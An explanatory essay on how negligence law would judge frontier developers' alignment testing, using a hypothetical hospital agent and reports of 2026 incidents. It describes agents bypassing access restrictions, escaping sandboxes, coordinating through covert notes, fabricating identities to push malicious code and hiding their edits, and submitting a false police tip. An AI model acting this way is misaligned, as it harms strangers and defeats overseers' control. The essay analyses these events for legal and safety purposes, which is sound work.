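# What negligence law would require of alignment testing for frontier AI models

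## Negligence law and alignment testing in outline

Negligence is the civil wrong of causing harm by failing to take reasonable care, and a person or company that commits it must compensate the victim. AI developers use alignment testing to find out whether a model will act against the intentions of the people who built it or use it. Frontier developers are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. If one of them deploys a model that injures someone in a way nobody asked for, the injured person can sue, and much of the trial will concern what the developer did beforehand to look for the fault.

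A hypothetical case illustrates both negligence law and alignment testing. A hospital gives an AI agent, a model that can operate a computer by itself, a list of overdue software updates to install. The list includes an update for the server that runs the bedside heart monitors, but the agent's account doesn't have permission to access that server. When it is denied access, the agent searches through old files, finds an administrator's password, and uses it to log in and install the update. The monitors go dark for twenty minutes, and the nurses miss a patient's cardiac arrest. Nobody told the agent to bypass the access restriction; it did so to finish its task.

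### What a plaintiff has to prove

Lawyers usually divide a negligence claim into duty, breach, causation and harm. The plaintiff (the person who sues) must show that the claim is more likely true than false, as Choi (2024) explains in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*. The details vary because each American state has its own negligence law.

Duty means that the defendant had a legal obligation to be careful towards the plaintiff. According to *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024), a company owes this duty for physical harm to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, with or without a contract. The patient can therefore sue the developer without having been its customer.

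Breach is conduct that falls below the standard of care, and most arguments about testing concern breach. The patient's lawyers would argue that a careful developer would have discovered before release how its agent responds to a locked server.

Causation requires that the injury would not have happened but for the defendant's carelessness, and that the link between the two is not too remote. In the hospital case, the developer could argue that another round of tests would not have changed the outcome, even though nobody would doubt that the agent's login shut down the monitors.

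Finally, the plaintiff must have suffered actual harm. Choi gives the example of a driver who runs a red light and hits nobody. The police may write a ticket, but no one has a negligence claim. Similarly, a developer that skips every test owes no damages if no harm results. Bodily injury and property damage count as harm. Purely financial loss usually does not, so the claim would be much weaker if the agent had used the password to pay the wrong supplier.

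### The reasonable person, the judge and the jury

Courts decide whether a defendant breached the duty of care by asking what a person of ordinary prudence would have done in the same position. The standard is objective. In Choi's example, courts expect the same care from a newly licensed teenager as from a professional racing driver. Likewise, they would not excuse an AI developer for not knowing about a technique in common use. What other laboratories do is evidence of reasonable care, but it is not conclusive, because a whole industry can be lax. Choi does not think the reasonable developer must adopt cutting-edge research before it is well established. Timing therefore matters in alignment testing, where a method can go from a research result to routine practice within a year.

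Choi also warns that the standard works best where people already agree on what good practice is. Software engineers have long tried to define reasonable development practices and remain divided. Courts do have some general factors to work with. Fathom, an AI governance organisation, lists the likelihood of the harm, its severity and the burden of further precautions. American lawyers know the comparison of these factors as the Hand formula.

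In a negligence case, the judge decides whether a duty exists and whether the plaintiff has produced enough evidence for a jury to find in her favour. If the answer to either is no, the case ends. Otherwise the jury decides whether the defendant was careless and whether the carelessness caused the injury. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by the Yale law professor Ramakrishnan, illustrates the judge's role with a driver who takes a longer route to the grocery store because it is prettier. The detour exposes more pedestrians to danger, but few judges would let a jury call it negligent, because ordinary social norms permit it. Ramakrishnan sees no such norm protecting a company that releases a potentially dangerous AI system. He doubts that many courts would keep that case from a jury, which is a plausible prediction.

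Jurors get very little guidance. California's standard negligence instruction, number 401, which Ramakrishnan reproduces, is four sentences long. It defines negligence as a lack of reasonable care, covers both actions and omissions, and compares the defendant with "a reasonably careful person" in the same situation. It then leaves the decision to the jurors: "You must decide how a reasonably careful person would have acted". It does not cover cost, probability, industry practice or testing, which jurors hear about from lawyers and expert witnesses.

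They typically return a general verdict, a single finding on the whole claim. If a jury found against the developer of the hospital agent, the next developer could not learn from the verdict which test had been missing. And most viable claims never get that far, as van der Merwe and colleagues point out, because the parties settle. (In England a judge sitting alone decides almost every negligence claim and gives reasons, so a ruling there would offer more guidance.)

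### Strict liability and products liability

Under strict liability, a defendant pays for the harm it caused no matter how careful it was. American courts apply this rule to abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a populated area, and are reluctant to add new activities to the list. Products liability covers businesses that sell or otherwise distribute defective products. Courts now judge many claims about design and warnings by tests close to reasonable care, despite products liability's reputation for strictness. A larger difference from negligence is that the jury in a products case examines the product, while the jury in a negligence case examines what the company's people did, including how they tested.

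Ramakrishnan concludes that negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing law, for two reasons. First, negligence applies even if a developer uses an agent only inside its own offices or thieves steal a model from its servers, whereas products liability does not, because there has been no sale or distribution. Second, when his article went to press, no state's courts had clearly settled whether software is a product.

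The decisions so far point in both directions:

- In October 2023 a California state court ruled that social media platforms are not products, while letting negligence claims against them proceed.
- A Missouri appeals court held in 2025 that the Lyft ride-hailing app is a product.
- In the same year a federal court in Florida treated a chatbot app as a product in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit over a teenager's suicide. The law firm McGuireWoods notes that the ruling covered defects in the app and excluded the ideas expressed in it. Character.AI agreed to settle in January 2026.
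- In March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent over addictive design features. According to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*, the court in that case was unwilling to extend products liability to the platforms.

Sanchez (2026), in *Are Apps Products?*, describes trial courts as inconsistent on that question because they lack guiding authority, and that was still a fair description in the summer of 2026. In May, the National Law Review listed the status of chatbots among the unsettled questions in the coordinated litigation over ChatGPT, where OpenAI calls its system a "software based service". Product claims against social media companies had reached New York's highest court by July, but the issue there, according to the Knight Institute's *Patterson v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026), is a federal immunity for online platforms. Whether chatbots are products may matter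 less for testing than it first appears, because a jury applying a design test close to reasonable care would hear much the same evidence about known risks and available safeguards as it would in a negligence case.

Some scholars think negligence is the wrong tool. Ramakrishnan describes, and rejects, an argument for this view by the law professor Gabriel Weil. Weil argues that when current science can neither predict nor prevent a model's behaviour, there is no reasonable precaution that a court could fault the developer for omitting, so only strict liability will compensate the victim. Ramakrishnan replies that a jury can judge the release itself, just as a drug company breaches its duty by selling a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. He also found no case in which an AI developer had defended itself by calling its model's dangerous behaviour unpredictable;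 each developer said that it had taken reasonable precautions. Ramakrishnan seems to be right about the doctrine, but it is harder to say how often juries would condemn the release of a model that is very useful to millions of people.

### Why it takes tests to find misalignment

Programmers write ordinary software line by line, and other programmers can read the code to see what it will do. A frontier model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which an automatic training process adjusts, first so that the model predicts the next word of a text and later so that it scores well on tasks. Nobody can tell from the weights whether the model will stay out of a locked server, so the developer has to test the model with one and observe what it does.

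Misalignment is a model's tendency to pursue aims or take actions that its developer and users did not intend. It differs from misuse, where the user wants the harm, and from incompetence, as when an agent installs the wrong update by mistake. Training can produce misalignment through reinforcement learning, in which a model is rewarded for success. A grader that checks only whether the task was completed will reward an agent that broke into a system as much as one that had permission to use it. METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, described this kind of incentive in a May 2026 report that Ramakrishnan quotes. Companies had told METR that they had seen models circumvent constraints, falsify verification and lie to users about whether a task was complete. METR inferred that training incentives caused this behaviour but did not demonstrate it.

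Researchers have also produced more dramatic behaviour, including blackmail, in artificial experiments, but they disagree about how much those experiments prove. The hospital case does not depend on them. Developers have themselves reported models getting round constraints, and a technical timeline published in July 2026 describes an incident in which an OpenAI model escaped from a contained testing environment and hacked into another company's online database.

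### One agent, five kinds of test

A developer usually begins with **capability evaluations**, which measure what a model can do. Testers build a copy of a hospital network, leave a password in an old file and order the model to get into the closed server. If the model fails after many attempts with good tools, the later tests matter less, but failure proves little if the testers made only a weak effort to get it to succeed. Ramakrishnan notes that slight retraining, or extra software around the model, can greatly improve performance, and that the best ways to draw out an ability may emerge only after release. A frontier model in 2026 would almost certainly pass this test. He writes, citing Anthropic, that such models arguably surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws, and reading a password from a file takes far less skill.

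**Propensity evaluations** leave out the order to break in. The agent gets the ordinary list of updates, with the password within reach, and testers record whether it reports the refusal, asks for permission or uses the password. They repeat the test several hundred times with different wording to measure how often the agent uses the password. A court could use that rate as a rough guide to how likely the harm was, and the developer can try to lower it by training the model further and testing again. The choice of what to measure also matters, because a patient hurt by an ordinary server outage would want to know whether anyone had tested for that kind of failure. Ramakrishnan observes that most published evaluation work has dealt with catastrophic risks in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and model autonomy, and that developers have only more recently committed to significant testing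 for child safety and mental health.

**Red-teaming** is the search for rare but reliable triggers of failure, which an average can hide. The testers tell the agent that patients will suffer if the updates are late. They write standing instructions that forbid unfinished tasks, or leave a forged note in which the administrator approves everything. One successful attack proves that the failure is possible, but it does not show how often the failure will occur in use and cannot amount to breach by itself. The UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, reported in December 2025 that it had found vulnerabilities in every system it had tested, so a court that equated any successful attack with carelessness would have to find the release of each one careless.

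A developer can be negligent in how it runs such a test, as well as in failing to run one. Van der Merwe and colleagues imagine researchers who prompt a model to create a computer worm, which then escapes and damages machines around the world. After the July 2026 escape, that scenario looks less far-fetched than it did in 2024.

An **audit of the agent's reasoning and internals** may help explain why it broke in, which a count of break-ins cannot do. Many current models write out intermediate reasoning before they act. An auditor who reads it may find that the agent noted the restriction and carried on, or that it took the password for part of its instructions. The first problem calls for different training and the second for clearer instructions. Written reasoning can omit what caused the action, so researchers also examine the model's weights and internal calculations, a field called interpretability.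 This generally requires access to the weights, which ordinary customers of a closed model do not have, so an outsider can audit the internals of such a model only if the developer agrees.

**Monitoring** continues the search for problems once people are using the model, often starting with the developer's own staff. Software records what the agent does and raises an alarm when, for example, it logs in with a password that nobody issued to it. If the developer keeps the model on its own servers, it can then suspend access or correct the model. It loses that ability if it publishes the weights for anyone to download, as Ramakrishnan stresses, and no alarm from the hospital would reach it, so it has to rely more on testing before release. A single alarm also gives the developer notice of the problem, so it cannot later claim not to have known.

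Suppose the patient's lawyers obtain the developer's records. The model could enter the closed server whenever testers ordered it to. In ordinary runs it used the password once in four hundred attempts, and red-teamers raised that to one in ten by adding a deadline. Nobody read the model's reasoning in those runs. The developer had an alarm for unauthorised logins but switched it on only for agents working inside the company. The developer would defend itself by pointing to the tests it ran, while the patient would argue that it should have done more. According to the National Law Review, plaintiffs in twelve coordinated cases against OpenAI similarly allege that the company rushed ChatGPT to market without adequate safety testing. Fathom expresses sympathy for the juror who must judge, ten years later, a company's choice of evaluations in a young and messy field. That juror would have to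 set aside what the field had learned since and decide whether the testing was enough given what the developer knew or should have known on the day of release.

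## Who is owed care, and which failures a developer should foresee

A judge will rarely doubt that a developer owed care to someone whom its model injured or whose property it damaged. The American Law Institute, whose Restatements summarise the law for state courts, treats such a duty as the ordinary rule for any conduct that creates a risk of physical harm. Judges sometimes make exceptions, and van der Merwe and colleagues point out that some have shielded gun manufacturers. But a judge doesn't need a precedent about AI to apply the ordinary rule, and could easily apply it to the patient whose heart monitor failed.

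Purely economic loss, meaning money lost without any injury to the claimant's body or property, is much harder to recover. The classic American case is *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931). Accountants carelessly audited a company's books, and a lender that relied on the audit lost its money. New York's highest court rejected the lender's negligence claim because the lender had no special relationship with the accountants. A claimant whose property is damaged, however, can also claim for the financial loss that follows. If the hospital agent had ruined the server, the hospital could claim for the server and for the income it lost while the server was down. A catering company that lost a day's orders from the hospital would normally get nothing, because none of its own property was damaged.

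Negligence law similarly limits liability for purely emotional harm. Ramakrishnan lists the main exceptions: people who were in physical danger themselves, people who saw a loved one die through someone's carelessness, and a few special relationships, such as a mortician's with a dead person's family. In 2011 a New Jersey court held that a restaurant owed vegetarians no duty of care to avoid the emotional distress they suffered after eating its meat. A teenager who suffers severe distress but no physical injury because a chatbot talks to him sexually fits none of these exceptions.

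### An agent that commits fraud

Ramakrishnan's main illustration of the gap is a sales agent. A business tells the agent to keep its online shop profitable, and the agent pursues that harmless goal by defrauding a customer. Even if the developer carelessly failed to test whether the agent would cheat people, the customer has no negligence claim, because she lost only money and had no special relationship with the developer. A human salesman would be liable for deceit, but the agent is not a legal person and no human intended the fraud. Ramakrishnan compares the developer to a stock trader whose parrot escapes and starts saying clever things about the markets. The trader owes nothing to people who buy shares because of what the parrot says, and under existing doctrine a court has no way to treat the developer differently.

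Ramakrishnan would widen the developer's own duty, requiring it to take reasonable care not to release agents that do things that would be intentional torts or crimes if a person did them. Examples include fraud and false imprisonment, as when a shop's security agent locks the doors on an innocent customer. The developer would be liable only if it had been careless, so a trial would depend largely on how well it had tested the agent for dishonesty. He rejects the alternative of making developers answer for their agents' wrongs as employers answer for their employees', partly because it would miss other careless companies, such as a testing firm that did its job badly, and partly because courts have no sensible benchmark for deciding when a model has been "negligent".

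He offers several reasons for the change. Developers have promised governments that they will guard against such behaviour, although he concedes that few victims will have relied on those promises. Courts have created new torts before when the law fell behind common moral views, as they did with invasion of privacy. The developer also made the agent, including its disposition to cheat, and so is more closely connected to the wrong than a company that hired a dishonest person. Here he cites *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023), in which New York's highest court allowed a claim against an investment bank over financial losses from its employee's fraud. The court stressed that the bank knew or should have known, from the employee's past behaviour, that he might commit fraud. The case is probably the most important precedent for testing, because a developer's records of testing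 an agent are the closest equivalent to an employee's work history.

The usual objection to such duties comes from *Ultramares* itself, where Benjamin Cardozo's opinion expressed his fear of liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". An audit can circulate among many lenders, and a popular model can give the same false assurance to far more people. Ramakrishnan takes this worry seriously and rejects any general duty to avoid causing financial loss or distress. Such a duty might expose a developer to claims from users who grieve when it retires a model, as some did when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in 2025. For fraud, he would require every element of the tort of deceit, including the victim's reasonable reliance.

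That is a good answer to the question of who can sue, since every claimant would have to show that the agent deceived her and that she reasonably believed it, but it does not limit the total amount of liability. The answer is also weaker for the further duties he considers, which might cover an agent that publishes private facts, makes a contract offer by mistake or gets into a database without permission. Until courts adopt some version of the proposal, a developer could test thoroughly for physical danger, ignore fraud and owe the defrauded customer nothing in negligence, though contract and consumer protection law might still help her.

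### The kind of harm and the path to it

Even where a duty exists, a defendant is liable only for the kind of harm that a reasonable person would have foreseen, though the way it comes about need not be foreseeable. In *Derdiarian v. Felix Contracting* (1980), a driver had an epileptic seizure and crashed into a roadside excavation that the contractor had protected with only a flimsy barrier. The impact covered a worker in boiling enamel. The contractor could not have predicted the seizure or the enamel, but New York's highest court upheld its liability because a car breaking into the site and hurting someone was the risk that a proper barrier would have reduced.

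Two British cases show that liability can depend on how a court describes the harm. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), a Scottish case, workmen left paraffin lamps beside an open manhole, and a boy was burned when a lamp fell in and exploded. Nobody could have expected an explosion, but the House of Lords found for the boy because burns from a lamp were foreseeable. In *Doughty v Turner* (1964), a lid slipped into a vat of molten liquid at a factory, and a chemical reaction that nobody then knew about caused an eruption that burned a worker. The English Court of Appeal ruled against the worker because it treated the eruption as a different kind of accident from a foreseeable splash.

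Van der Merwe and colleagues call foreseeability "somewhat nebulous and pliable", and add that courts sometimes declare an injury unforeseeable because liability would seem unfair. In their example, a user tells a model to make money, and the model hacks into bank accounts. Neither the user nor the developer predicted this, but the developer could arguably have foreseen it. They thought in 2024 that the developer might well be liable under existing law. Ramakrishnan's later analysis of fraud suggests that liability is less likely than they thought if the victims lost only money.

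### What an expert is presumed to know

A developer cannot defend itself just by saying it did not know of the danger. The leading American authority is *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973). Clarence Borel installed asbestos insulation for more than thirty years and developed a fatal lung disease. The manufacturers argued that they could not have known of the danger to insulation workers when they sold the material. A federal appeals court upheld the verdict against them and held manufacturers to "the knowledge and skill of an expert". Under that standard, a manufacturer must keep up with scientific discoveries and test its product, and it must do more research the more dangerous the product may be. None of the manufacturers had tested how its insulation affected the workers who used it.

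*Borel* was a products liability case about missing warnings, and courts may decide that a model is not a product. The case's reasoning still carries over fairly easily to negligence, because a court would compare a frontier developer with a reasonable frontier developer, which would also be an expert.

Some courts do not treat failure to test as a separate wrong. In *Kociemba v. Searle*, a 1980s case about a contraceptive device, a federal court in Minnesota reasoned that the injury comes from a bad design, a manufacturing fault or a missing warning, and that a missing test cannot injure anyone by itself. A California appeals court took a similar view in *Valentine v. Baxter* (1999), which concerned breast implants, and refused to hold the manufacturer liable for not running long-term tests whose results nobody knew.

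In such courts, a plaintiff who proves only that a developer skipped a propensity evaluation will probably lose. She has to connect the omission to a decision that hurt her, such as releasing the model at all, or releasing it without a safeguard. The omission still helps her show what the developer should have known when it made that decision. What an expert in this field should have known changes from month to month, and the incidents of 2026 provide some unusually precise dates for that knowledge.

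### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The company that OpenAI's escaped agents hacked in July 2026 was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can find and exploit security flaws, and they were looking for its answers. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards in order to see the models' full ability. An unreleased research model did most of the damage. The technical report that OpenAI published in August gives this sequence:

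- **8 May.** During a training run, an agent received a task that depended on online files it could not reach. It tried to get to the internet through Artifactory, an internal service that supplied software packages, and failed.
- **12 to 26 May.** Agents began leaving notes for one another in Artifactory. By 26 May some had used a flaw in the service to get online. Around that time an internal team noticed both the notes and the forbidden internet access.
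- **26 and 27 June.** Agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator access to Artifactory. An alert led responders to the run, but on-call staff advised that it did not have to stop.
- **4 to 7 July.** The agents' activity knocked Artifactory out. OpenAI discovered the administrator-level break-in, took the service offline, blocked the known weaknesses and restarted its cyber evaluations.
- **8 to 13 July.** Agents found another, previously unknown flaw in Artifactory and got online again. With login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed, they worked their way into its systems and ran code on 41 production servers.
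- **19 to 21 July.** OpenAI detected suspicious activity, connected it to Hugging Face a day later and then disclosed it publicly.

The July break-in is close to a textbook example of a foreseeable kind of harm arriving by an unforeseeable path. OpenAI could not have known about the flaw that let the agents out on 8 July. But it had known since late May that agents were using Artifactory to reach the internet, and since 5 July that they had taken control of it. An expert would expect a capable agent to look for another way out after losing one.

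OpenAI answers that the leaders who handled the July response did not know about the message board or its significance. This is a weak legal defense, since American courts generally attribute to a company what its employees learn in the course of their work. OpenAI also says that early signals could have triggered an earlier response "with the benefit of hindsight". That argument deserves more weight, because warnings are always clearer to someone who knows the outcome. But the decision of 27 June is harder to excuse this way, because responders had by then traced the activity to a specific evaluation and seen that agents were using Artifactory to move around the network.

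*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board during the incident were among the 198 ExploitGym tasks, out of 898, that no OpenAI model had ever solved. OpenAI found this link only afterwards, but the agents' written reasoning included a remark that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized", which would have been a plain warning to anyone reading it at the time.

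### The UK AI Security Institute's test

Later the same month, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) also had an incident. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge across seven models. The investigators counted 19 unauthorised actions by agents on the live internet, in ten of the runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions, in nine of its 43 runs (about one in five).

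In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the change, and UK AISI found no resulting harm. The testers had deliberately given the agent internet access and turned off its cyber safeguards, so it did not have to escape from anything. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to conclude that the challenge had no solution within the rules.

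By its own account, UK AISI had accepted the risk of open internet access for earlier models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". It had not told the agent to leave real people alone, because it had not been clear that a model with alignment training needed that instruction. It also did not monitor the runs in real time.

UK AISI says it did not foresee the extent and severity of the behaviour, and the fake identities do seem to have been new, but the more general danger was not new. In February, according to Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026), Anthropic had reported that an earlier model, Opus 4.6, was more willing than its predecessors to manipulate or deceive others when told to pursue a narrow goal single-mindedly. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July, and UK AISI's agents misbehaved between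 25 and 28 July, so UK AISI had as little as four days to change its testing programme. However, Porcaro (2026) mentions in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* that UK AISI had itself just reported an attempt by a model to break into its testing infrastructure in search of answers to an impossible benchmark.

The case also raises the question of who should pay if such a test does hurt someone. UK AISI chose the conditions, and Anthropic made the model. Ramakrishnan suggests that companies other than the developer should perhaps be liable only for gross negligence or recklessness, and that non-profit safety testers might deserve complete immunity. Leniency is reasonable because society wants outsiders to test these models, but complete immunity would leave a stranger to the test, such as the software maintainer, to bear the losses from carelessness that the tester could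 have avoided.

### Anthropic's report on real websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, reported that Claude models had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got round restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic said the cases it had found had minimal impact and were much less severe than its earlier cybersecurity incidents.

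The false tip to the Philadelphia police came from an automated exercise in which Claude Haiku 4.5 invented and carried out tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July it reached a page about an unsolved murder and filled in the tip form, writing that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to police, who learned of it only when Anthropic contacted them in October.

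According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), which quotes the company's report, the model's instructions banned logins, new accounts, purchases, the use of personal data and destructive submissions, but "did not rule out form submissions". Anthropic could present this list as evidence of care, but it is also evidence that the company foresaw unwanted actions on strangers' websites and did not prohibit one common way of taking them.

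The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Such a delay also matters legally, because a company may be responsible for knowing what its own records contain. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a more serious case. In January an early version of Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to another organisation's system during a test. An evaluation partner had set up the environment wrongly, so the model had internet access although its instructions said it did not. A first search of about 141,000 transcripts missed the incident. Anthropic found it in August and then extended the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. No court would expect staff to read that many, but Anthropic relied heavily on automation and published the results by 9 September. It will therefore be difficult for a large developer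 to argue in future that it could not have searched its records.

### When the test is the danger

In all of these incidents the risk came from testing or internal use, and no customer was involved. The courts that refuse to treat a missing test as a separate wrong were dealing with companies that had tested too little, but a stranger whose computers an agent damages during a test can complain about what the testers did, such as leaving internet access open or letting a run continue after an alarm. The ordinary duty of care covers that conduct, as it would cover a chemical company whose laboratory caught fire.

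Internal use can also reveal dangers that a short test misses. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that Anthropic had introduced a 24-hour alignment review before wider internal use of the model, but that the most concerning behaviours emerged only later, in monitored internal use. From the day its monitors record such behaviour, a developer knows about it and has to take care in light of that knowledge.

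Porcaro, a law professor at Duke, draws a more radical conclusion from the OpenAI breaches. He argues that courts should treat advanced AI like dynamite and impose strict liability, because some danger remains however careful the developer is. Detailed accounts published later give his argument mixed support. Agents did find flaws that nobody knew about, but OpenAI and UK AISI also describe several ordinary omissions, which negligence law is well suited to address.

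The greater obstacle for victims is the kind of loss. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that repeatedly enters a company's database, damages nothing, and forces the company to spend heavily on investigating and protecting itself. Existing tort law gives the company no remedy, in his view. Hugging Face's position looks uncomfortably similar, unless it could persuade a court that the agents had damaged its property. The software maintainer and the Philadelphia police lost mainly time. So these incidents may matter less as lawsuits in their own right than as evidence in a later case about physical harm, where a plaintiff could use them to prove what developers knew. (Plaintiffs in the first lawsuits over safety testing have their own uses for them.)

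### Whether a misaligned act is unforeseeable

The law asks about the kind of harm, so a developer facing that later case needs to show that the kind was unforeseeable. It is not enough to say that nobody can predict exactly what a misaligned model will do. Nobody predicted that an agent would invent people to get a code change approved, or that agents would turn a software store into a message board, but the contractor in *Derdiarian* could not predict the seizure either.

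Much then depends on how the kind of harm is described. Everything is foreseeable if the description is as broad as "an AI system hurts someone", which makes the requirement meaningless, and nothing is if it is as narrow as "an agent uses a forgotten password on a heart-monitor server". The most sensible description lies in between: an agent that cannot finish its task by permitted means gets round a restriction and interferes with a system it has no right to use. Developers already classify behaviour at about this level. Anthropic said that most of the cases in its October report were forms of "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping. OpenAI lists persistence on seemingly impossible tasks among the patterns behind the Hugging Face incident. It would be odd for a company that uses such a category in its own safety work to argue in court that the category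 was too vague to foresee.

Developers may also argue that earlier warnings came from artificial tests, which a model can mistake for a game. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined this possibility for UK AISI by running the model in simulated copies of the original test. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers showed similar results. The investigators recommend treating bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions that it is in one. After October 2026, a developer that dismisses such a result without investigating further will have trouble arguing that the real event was unforeseeable.

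A developer can still defend itself by arguing that a really new kind of harm was unforeseeable. In early May, OpenAI could fairly have said that it did not expect agents on separate tasks to organise themselves through a software store, but by the end of the month its staff had seen them do it. *Borel* narrows the defence further by treating a developer as knowing whatever current research and proportionate testing would have revealed. Anthropic's Alignment Science blog describes agents altering records, hiding a code change, mislabelling a transcript and coaching a human to act for them. Its stated purpose is to let developers measure similar failures, and a developer that never tries to measure them will find it hard to call them unforeseeable.

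The hospital agent's release date could therefore decide whether its developer should have foreseen the failure. In 2023 the developer might have persuaded a court that the risk of an agent taking an administrator's password was fanciful. By the autumn of 2026 it would have to concede that the risk was real and argue instead that one break-in in four hundred runs was too few to justify the cost of more testing.

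## Weighing a test's cost against the harm it could prevent

Whether one break-in in four hundred runs is rare enough depends on how often the agent will encounter a locked server, how much damage a break-in can do, and how burdensome it would be to prevent one. American courts can weigh these factors with the Hand formula, under which reasonable care requires a precaution if its burden (B) is less than the probability of harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L).

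Suppose hospitals use the agent so widely that it meets a locked server 10,000 times a year. At the rate in the developer's own records, it would break in about 25 times a year. If 1% of break-ins cause a death or serious injury, and each counts as a $10 million loss, the expected harm is $2.5 million a year. These figures are invented. The developer had already built an alarm for unauthorised logins but left it off for customers. Switching it on would probably cost far less than $2.5 million, so unless the alarm hardly ever worked, the developer would lose this argument.

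That case is easy because the developer already knew about the tendency. It is harder to say how much a developer should pay for a test that may find nothing.

### The barge in New York Harbor

The formula comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), a decision by the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, about a sunken barge. In January 1944, two men from a tug carelessly adjusted the mooring lines of a group of barges in New York Harbor. The group broke loose, and one barge, the *Anna C*, struck a tanker whose propeller made a hole in its hull. Tugs nearby had pumps that could have kept the *Anna C* afloat, but nobody knew it was leaking. The bargee employed to look after it had gone ashore 21 hours earlier. It sank with its cargo of flour, and the court had to decide whether the barge's owner should bear part of the loss for leaving it unattended.

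Judge Learned Hand reviewed a century of decisions about barges left without a bargee and found no general rule. He wrote that an owner's duty depends on the probability that the barge will break away (P), the gravity of the injury if it does (L), and the burden of adequate precautions (B). He suggested that the formula B < PL might make the idea clearer, but he never put numbers into it. A storm or a crowded harbour raises the risk, but "the barge must not be the bargee's prison". The court held only that this owner, in a busy wartime harbour, should have had a bargee aboard during daylight working hours unless the bargee had an excuse for being away. The owner recovered all of the damages for the collision but only two thirds of those for the sinking.

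The bargee's job was a kind of monitoring. The court thought the tug's men would have ignored any protest from him about the lines, so he could not have stopped the barges from breaking loose. He could have noticed the leak, but that would have saved the barge only because pumps were close by.

The court also considered one specific precaution, keeping a man aboard in daylight, rather than whether the owner had spent enough on safety overall. In this marginal form of the formula, a plaintiff names a precaution that the defendant left out, and the court compares its extra cost with the extra harm it would have prevented. A developer can therefore be negligent for skipping a $10,000 check even if it has spent $50 million on testing. It may also have been careful despite spending very little, if no further test was worth the cost.

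### What a test is worth

A locked door prevents harm just by being locked. A test prevents harm only if there is a fault, the test finds it, and the developer then does something effective about it. Hand's PL therefore has to be multiplied by two further probabilities:

Expected harm avoided = (chance of a dangerous tendency) × (chance it causes harm if missed) × (loss) × (chance the test finds it) × (chance the repair works)

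"Repair" can mean retraining the model, adding a safeguard or cancelling the release. Cancelling almost always works, but it costs the most. The following figures are invented:

| Term | Figure | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if the harm occurs | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| Chance the model has the dangerous tendency | 2% | $200 million |
| Chance it causes the harm if missed | 5% | $10 million |
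| Chance the test finds it | 40% | $4 million |
| Chance the repair works | 75% | $3 million |

On these figures, negligence law would not require a test that costs $5 million. It would require the test if the loss were more than about $16.7 billion. At a loss of $100 billion, for example, the test would prevent $30 million of expected harm.

A second test is worth less than the first. If the first finds nothing, the chance that the model has the tendency falls from 2% to about 1.2%, because the test would have caught 40% of dangerous models. A second, independent test of equal power is then worth about $1.8 million if the loss would be $10 billion. But assuming independence is optimistic, because two tests that put the agent in similar simulated offices will tend to miss the same faults, especially if the model detects that both are tests. If the second test catches only a tenth of the dangerous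 models that got past the first, it is worth $450,000. A developer with money for one more test should usually choose a different kind. After a propensity evaluation, for example, it could audit the agent's reasoning.

False alarms add to the burden of testing. In the example, 98% of models are harmless. If the test wrongly flags a tenth of those, and each false alarm costs $2 million to investigate, the burden rises by about $200,000. If each one delays a release at a cost of $50 million, the burden rises by $4.9 million, nearly doubling the cost of the test. The burden also includes any danger the test creates for strangers, as in the incidents at OpenAI and UK AISI.

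Developers can measure some of these quantities. Anthropic trained three models to commit sabotage, such as deleting data or damaging code, and mixed them with two benign ones. A human auditor, working with an automated agent, then had to pick out the saboteurs using a lighter version of the company's pre-release alignment audit. This tests how often the audit finds a real fault and how often it raises a false alarm. Five models allow only rough estimates, and because the saboteurs weren't trained to hide, the results are little evidence of how well the audit would work on models that do.

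In separate work called AuditBench, Anthropic ran an automated auditor 16 times on each target model with each of 13 sets of tools. Sixteen runs still leave much uncertainty. If an auditor succeeded in eight of them, its true success rate on that model could plausibly be anywhere from 28% to 72%. At those rates, the test in the example above is worth between $2.1 million and $5.4 million, so a court could not say with confidence whether the law required a $5 million test.

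### A cheap test for a rare disease

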